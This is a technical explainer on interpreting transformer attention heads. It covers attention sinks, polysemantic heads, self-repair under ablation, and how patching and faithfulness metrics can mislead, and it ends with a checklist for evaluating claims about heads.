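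Sinks make attention maps hard to read. If a head's attention to the first token falls from 98% to 94%, the map hardly changes, but the share left for all other tokens triples from 2% to 6%. Sinks can also distort averages. In Dangal and Shakya's measurements, attention usually declined with distance, but in LLaMA it jumped to several times its short-range level at exactly 100 tokens, because the sampling scheme had made that distance coincide with the first token.

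Cunningham and Muça Cirone dispute the view that sinks are merely inactive. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's value vector tends to point slightly away from those of other tokens (an average cosine of about −0.2), while the other tokens' vectors tend to point slightly towards one another (about 0.2). Small weights on many irrelevant tokens would therefore add up to an output in a common direction, which the sink partly cancels. For example, if the sink's value is −0.5 and the average value elsewhere is 2, the head's output is zero when 80% of the attention is on the sink, but −0.5 when all of it is.

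Shrinking the sink's value vector made the model's predictions steadily worse, so the vector does affect the output. This doesn't fully establish its cancelling role, because later layers may rely on the sink's usual contribution as a constant.

Some recent models have a separate way to switch off a head, an output gate that multiplies the head's output by learned factors that depend on the current input. These gates are unrelated to gate heads and gate features. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that the most effective version reduces attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that gates removed sinks only when they depended on the current input. This supports the explanation that ordinary models use sinks as a substitute for a gate. The input-dependent gates hardly affected how well the models predicted text.

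A gate doesn't guarantee an attention map free of sinks, however. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) tested small models after brief training and found that gated and ordinary models differed by less than the variation between training runs. The gates had apparently not learned to close. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that the first token in DeepSeek-V4 can still attract a lot of attention, even though the model has a dedicated parameter to absorb spare attention. It also warns that punctuation can act as a sink but often gathers information from earlier tokens as well. Heavy attention to a comma could mean that the head is idle or that it is reading a summary of the clause.

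### Labels from narrow datasets

Researchers usually name a head after the task on which they found it. Luger and colleagues examined several heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku on a broad range of text and found that the names often described only part of what the heads do.

One early-layer head was known to measure the width of the current line by attending from one line break to the previous one. On a broad range of text, it also connects the parts of long words and years that the tokenizer splits, such as "interpret" and "ability" or "1" and "776". To check whether these are separate behaviours, the researchers applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The head's queries, keys and outputs each formed three distinct clusters. Heads like this one, which perform unrelated functions, are called polysemantic.

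A correct label for a head can still miss the limits of its behaviour. The features behind the head's attention suggested that the head responds to all years from 1000 to 1999, which the tokenizer splits in the same way. When the researchers tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

The second head selects the "correct answer" in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts on which it was most active contained such questions. Its OV circuit copies whatever it attends to, while its QK circuit seems to match a sign that the model is about to produce relevant content with content that the model has marked as relevant. The head does this in dialogues and sentiment classification as well as in multiple-choice questions. The features differ from case to case, but the head's key weights map them close together. Luger and colleagues think this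 is probably one general function, though they have no description of it precise enough to test on every example.

Luger and colleagues did not test whether a query feature for "about to say an answer" carries part of the model's own prediction or only marks the point in the text where an answer belongs.

The head behind the "Ivory" example has the opposite problem, because its rule works well in a narrow test but poorly outside it. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country, although one city is foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. The head's weights fit this result. A country and its own cities have somewhat similar directions in the residual stream (an average cosine of 0.17), but the head's query for the country and its keys for those cities point in partly opposite directions (−0.47).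 But on ordinary text, many examples did not clearly follow the rule, and some had nothing to do with places.

Concordance heads, gate heads and router heads also got their names from narrow tests, so they may do other things in ordinary text. Copy suppression is better supported as a general label for L10H7 because McDougall and colleagues studied that head on web text.

Attention maps can still help researchers decide where to look. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) trains an image model on attention patterns from Java code and proposes using it to select heads for closer study. Collecting patterns from every head at once takes little compute, unlike running most causal tests.

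### One function in several heads

A function can also be spread over several heads. In a simple case, each head can perform the function alone, as the backup name movers can. In attention superposition, the heads implement more functions than there are heads, and some functions exist only in their combined output.

Suppose two attention heads have to complete "keep in mind", "keep at bay" and "keep up appearances". When head A attends fully to "keep", it adds 2 to the logit of "mind" and 1.5 to the logit of "appearances". When head B attends fully to "keep", it adds 2 to the logit of "bay" and 1.5 to the logit of "appearances". Head A attends to "keep" from "in", and head B attends to it from "at". From "up", each head puts half its attention on "keep" and the rest on an attention sink.

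| Current word | mind | bay | appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| in (head A only) | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| at (head B only) | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| up (half of A and half of B) | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

The two heads together complete all three phrases correctly. At "up", however, head A alone favours "mind" and head B alone favours "bay", so studying each head separately would not reveal one that favours "appearances".

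A head can be polysemantic without superposition because it can write to many directions, which lets it keep unrelated functions separate without relying on other heads. A neuron writes to only one direction, so later components need other neurons to tell its different meanings apart. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether their line-width head keeps its functions separate in this way.

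The evidence for superposition across heads is indirect. Jermyn and colleagues found that multitoken transcoders became much less efficient when each feature was restricted to one head. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of two layers together. It needed only about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders to reach the same error, which suggests that some representations span layers. But heads that duplicate one another's information would also make joint compression easier. In 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected superposition but knew of no confirmed example in a real language model.

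### Sparse replacements for attention layers

If heads are the wrong units, researchers can try to replace an attention layer with a larger number of simpler parts, only a few of which are active at a time. The main approaches differ in how they treat attention patterns.

| Method | Attention pattern | Main gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder on the layer's output | Already applied by the original heads | Training can use one position at a time | Features have no fixed link to heads or source positions |
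| Multitoken transcoder | Mixture of the original heads' patterns | Shows where information comes from and where it goes | Training needs whole texts, and the patterns remain unexplained |
| Low-Rank Sparse Attention | New QK circuits shared by groups of features | Includes its own account of where to attend | The new QK circuits are still complex |
| Replacement layer with many simple heads | A new pattern for each head | Could explain both where heads attend and what they copy | Jermyn and colleagues could not get it to train well |

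The first three methods allow each feature to write in only one direction. This separates the functions of a polysemantic head and can bring together a function spread across several heads, but it also splits up general functions. An induction head can copy almost any token, so it becomes many features for particular tokens. L10H7 would probably be split the same way, with one feature for suppressing "love" and another for "Adobe", which would make the rule that connects them harder to see.

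A replacement layer with new attention patterns carries a further risk, because it can reproduce the original layer's output through a different mechanism. Luger and colleagues suggest starting with a head whose functions are already clear. For the line-width head, researchers would look for three separate heads in the replacement, each with one of the original head's behaviours, and check whether their combined output matches the original's. Jermyn and colleagues were working on a method that pairs each query feature with a single key feature and trains the pairs to reproduce a head's attention pattern.

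Another option is to train models that are simpler from the start. Jain and Wallace recommended sparse attention, which gives most positions a weight of exactly zero, so those positions contribute nothing directly, however long their value vectors are. In a deep transformer, this guarantee applies only to one head at a time. Information from an excluded position can still arrive through other heads or through a position that gathered it earlier, as the Zambia features did at "a".

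Sparse weights address a different problem, the number of connections to examine. A head whose matrices are mostly zeros can match and copy fewer features, so it should have fewer connections. Either restriction could lower the model's performance. Both would also have to be in place during training, so the explanations would describe the new model and not necessarily the dense models in use.

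## How ablation and patching can mislead

Suppose that one head copies a name from the text and adds 4 to the logit difference, and that a later head responds to this prediction by subtracting 1.5. Removing the copying head also removes the −1.5, because the later head has nothing left to suppress. The logit difference therefore falls by only 2.5, although direct logit attribution assigns 4 to the copying head. Both figures are correct, because attribution measures what the head itself writes, while ablation measures how the model behaves without it.

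*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the removed head's direct effect. Here the logit difference changes by −2.5 and the head's direct effect on it changes by −4, so self-repair is −2.5 − (−4) = 1.5. Any head that reads the model's current prediction can cause self-repair, because its output depends on what earlier heads have written.

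### Negative heads and backup heads

To measure self-repair in the indirect-object task, McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers and compared each later head's contribution to the logit difference before ($x_c$) and after ($y_c$). The share of the repair due to head $c$ is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

The two main negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, together account for 39%.

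Backup heads also contribute. They raise the logit of whatever name they attend to, but they attend less to a name when the name movers copy it. Negative heads attend more to a name the name movers copy, and they lower its logit. Removing the name movers therefore makes the backup heads copy more and the negative heads suppress less, and both changes raise the logit difference.

Backup heads seem to adjust to what earlier heads have done without reading which token the model predicts. McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' signal that lies along the correct name's unembedding direction, and most backup heads contributed about as much as before.

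Negative heads also compensate for one another. Once L10H7 has suppressed a predicted token, L11H10 has less of a prediction to respond to. Removing L10H7 often makes L11H10 suppress more, so ablation can understate how much L10H7 suppresses.

### Self-repair in ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair outside this one task. In seven models, from Pythia-160M to Llama 7B, they replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model compensated for part of the lost effect.

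The amount of repair after a head was ablated varied greatly between heads and between tokens. Sometimes the repair exceeded the loss, so the model predicted the right token better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the direct effect hardly predicted what ablation would do.

Some of the repair needs no later head or MLP, because it comes from the normalisation before the unembedding. Removing a head that writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream makes the final vector shorter. The normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges the contributions that remain. If $S$ is the scaling factor before the ablation and $S'$ the factor after it, and no other component responds, the correct token's logit $z$ changes by

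$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. For example, let the logit be 15, the lost direct effect 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ only 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the normalisation has made up for more than half of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They treat the figure as evidence that this compensation exists, not as a precise measurement. To get a usable average, they had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100, and they note that 30% might partly mean that normalisation repairs more than the whole effect in 30% of cases. They also sometimes describe the figure as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity.

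Another cause is a small number of neurons in the last MLP that normally cancel part of what an earlier head writes, and cancel less when that head is ablated. In Llama 7B, whose last MLP has 11,008 neurons, the single neuron that repaired the most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons do this on different prompts. Many other neurons also change slightly, in ways that offset one another. Rushing and Nanda give no overall share for this mechanism, because small changes to the experimental setup could easily change the figure.

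One speculative explanation for self-repair is that each layer corrects the draft prediction it receives instead of performing a fixed step in a longer procedure. If an early head fails to make a correction, the residual stream still contains the error, and a later head can correct it. One piece of evidence comes from L21H1, a head in GPT-2 Medium. Adding the head's own output to its input reduced its direct effect in proportion to the amount added. However, previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired this way.

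Self-repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than for measuring them. A few heads usually matter far more than the others, so they may still rank at the top even when their effects are greatly underestimated. Errors are likely for heads near the cut-off. A measurement such as "this head accounts for a quarter of the effect" is much less reliable than the ranking of the top heads.

### Activations the model never produces

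An ablated model runs on combinations of activations that it was not trained to handle and that text may never produce. Rushing and Nanda show how easily this can mislead. They measured how often ablating one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M made the normalisation factor smaller. This happened on 90.66% of the selected tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 98.75% when they replaced it with its average output, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero.

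Zeroing another last-layer head sometimes raised the logit of the right token even though the head had been supporting it. In this model, only the normalisation could respond to that ablation. In the example above, a ratio of 1.05 instead of 1.02 would raise the logit by 0.75 − 0.525 = 0.225. A researcher who saw only the ablation result could mistake a helpful head for a negative one.

Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the normalisation factor, using path patching to limit what the change can reach, or avoiding zero ablation. In research on confidence, however, freezing would hide most of what entropy neurons do, because they work through the normalisation. Reporting the result both with and without freezing is safer.

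Researchers can also check how unusual their interventions are. Kumaran and colleagues found that steering, patching, averaging and swapping all changed Gemma's activations by no more than they naturally vary between trials. But even a small change can produce an unnatural state if it moves activations in a direction that never occurs with ordinary text.

### Scores that depend on the test

A faithfulness score depends on both how good the circuit is and how researchers disable the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then retested the indirect-object circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported a faithfulness score of 87%.

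| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components, not whole components | Substantially higher |
| Insert values from another prompt, not an average | Lower, clearly so only for whole components |
| Ablate the circuit's components at every position outside its description, or ignore positions altogether | See below |
| Average over a larger reference set | Higher |
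| Use only prompts that mention the subject first | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

The third row concerns token positions. The circuit's description specifies the positions in the sentence where each component matters, and a test can either use those positions or treat all positions alike. Miller and colleagues got consistently lower scores when they treated all positions alike.

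Some combinations scored above 100% and others below zero. Ablating connections at the specified positions best matches Wang's description of the circuit, and the median score in that test was well over 100%.

A circuit's score also depends on whether you average across prompts before or after dividing by the full model's result. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The averages are 2.25 and 2, so dividing them gives a score of 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Scores on individual prompts also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can have a good average score and still behave unlike the model on many prompts.

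Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task, not that the scores are meaningless. Zero ablation also removes the mechanism that signals that a name should come next, so a circuit has to include it to score well. Mean ablation leaves that mechanism in place and tests only the choice between names. The type of ablation also matters for heads that read confidence. If the model is confident throughout the reference texts, a head's average output will still signal confidence, so replacing the head's output with that average may seem harmless.

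### A patch that opens a dormant path

Researchers can also patch a single direction within an activation. If $a$ is the activation in the current run, $a'$ the one from another run, and $v$ a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

$$a + \bigl((a' - a) \cdot v\bigr)\, v$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching a subspace of a model's activations can change the output as expected without touching the path that the model normally uses. Its simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$. The three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$. Only unit 3 passes the number on, since unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero.

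Now let $x$ be 1 and patch from a run where $x$ is 5, along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2. The hidden units change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had replaced the copied number. But no real input activates unit 2. Checking the size of the change would not reveal this, because the patch moves the activation by 2.8, while the two natural activations are 5.7 apart.

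Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the position of the repeated name, and the name movers, which use that signal. Wang's team had found no significant contribution from this MLP. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in its hidden activations so that patching it would make the model behave as if the two names had switched places. For comparison, they trained another direction in the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed.

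| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part is the part that cannot affect later computation. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues approximated it as the part that does not affect the name movers' queries. All three patches give consistent results in the residual stream, as they should if the model uses the direction. In the MLP, patching the whole activation slightly strengthens the right answer, even though that activation includes the trained direction. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so an effective patch is weak evidence of what this layer has learned.

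*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues against calling these results illusions. The paper applies the test in the middle row of the table to unit 3 of the small network, which everyone accepts as the real path. Without its disconnected part, the patch moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so a correct explanation fails the test.

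The figure of 1.8 comes from using the shortened direction without rescaling it. Rescaling it to length 1, as the formula requires, gives the full 5. But the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory also gives 5 after rescaling, so the test can't distinguish the two in this network. This may be peculiar to networks with a single output, where every direction has the same connected part, whereas GPT-2's MLP writes to 768 dimensions.

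Wu and colleagues also note that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the logit difference because several components often contribute to the same task, and three components with effects of this size would together change the answer. On either view, the experiment does not show that GPT-2 normally sends the names' positions through this MLP. The comparison with the whole activation is the most useful safeguard, and it doesn't depend on how researchers rescale a direction.

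### Several explanations that fit

The small network also has more than one exact explanation. Its output is the sum of the contributions of three perpendicular directions: $x$ from the direction halfway between units 1 and 2, $-x$ from the direction at right angles to it in the same plane, and $x$ from unit 3. One explanation is that unit 3 carries the number while the other two directions cancel. Another is that the halfway direction carries it while unit 3 cancels the remaining direction. Patching either path from the run with 5 gives an output of 5. Patching both at once gives 9, so the two paths are different.

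Wu and colleagues think several descriptions of the same network are valid in this case. Makelov and colleagues agree that the choice between them is arbitrary in the small network, but argue that it isn't in a transformer, where the alternative description would have to mix activations from separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. This supports preferring one description but doesn't prove that only one exists.

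Even knowing the program a network runs doesn't always settle which connections belong in its circuit. Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from written programs instead of training. One computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x", and its attention head needs one of its connections only for the position of each token. Zero ablation removes the position information, so by that test the connection belongs in the circuit. Patching in the connection's value from another input leaves the positions unchanged, so under patching the circuit works without it.

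An earlier comparison tested three automated search methods that relied on patching against a circuit defined by zero ablation, and none of the three seemed to recover it fully. When Miller and colleagues tested them against a circuit defined by the same patching the methods used, and had every method score connections, all three recovered it perfectly. In this case, stating which ablation defines the circuit removes the ambiguity.

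For heads that may read the model's prediction, the competing explanation is usually that they respond to the text. If both explanations fit every prompt in a dataset, a higher score on that dataset doesn't show which one is correct.

### When an intervention changes nothing

A null result shows that the model can produce the behaviour without the part that researchers removed, but the model may still normally use that part, because another route may carry the same signal. For example, blocking the direct connection to the stored state had no effect on Gemma's stated confidence until a shorter prompt removed most of the alternative routes.

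Small effects are ambiguous for the same reason. When Kumaran and colleagues averaged out the state at the line break in one layer, the ratings changed only partly. They suggest that other layers may still have supplied the confidence, or other pathways may have compensated.

A null result is more informative if the same intervention has a clear effect on a route known to matter, and if blocking the likely alternatives together also changes nothing. Measuring logits as well as answers also helps, because an answer's logit can fall a lot without the answer changing.

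### Information the model does not use

Decoding information from an activation doesn't show that the model uses it. In the layer 8 MLP of GPT-2 Small, for example, a probe could learn the order of the names from a signal that doesn't reach the rest of the model. The MLP's hidden activation has 3,072 dimensions, and its output matrix reduces them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. The disconnected part of the trained direction lies in those dimensions. It distinguishes the two orders of the names better than the connected part does, but patching it alone has no effect.

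Probes for the output distribution are especially easy to overinterpret. The remaining layers compute that distribution from the residual stream, so a late state must contain most of the information that determines it. A probe that predicts the distribution's entropy from a late state may show only that the state contains the information the model uses to make its next prediction.

### Tests to apply to a paper

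A claim that a head carries information about the model's own output distribution should pass at least these tests:

1. The text stays the same while the researchers change the prediction, and the head's attention or output changes with it.
2. The change affects only the part of the activation that represents the prediction. It works for many different tokens, and equally large changes in other directions have much less effect.
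3. The head responds differently to two predictions that have the same leading token but different probabilities, including when only the support for rival tokens differs. Otherwise, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that the head reads the push towards one token.
4. The effect also appears when the researchers insert a whole activation from a real run, not just a direction they trained to produce it.
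5. Transferring this head's output alone passes the effect on to later components. The paper reports both the head's direct effect and the result of ablating it, so that self-repair is visible.
6. The result holds with a second kind of ablation and a second metric. The paper shows how much it varies between prompts and compares the head with random heads from the same layers.
7. The test prompts include cases where an explanation based only on the text predicts something else, and the researchers did not use those prompts to choose the head.
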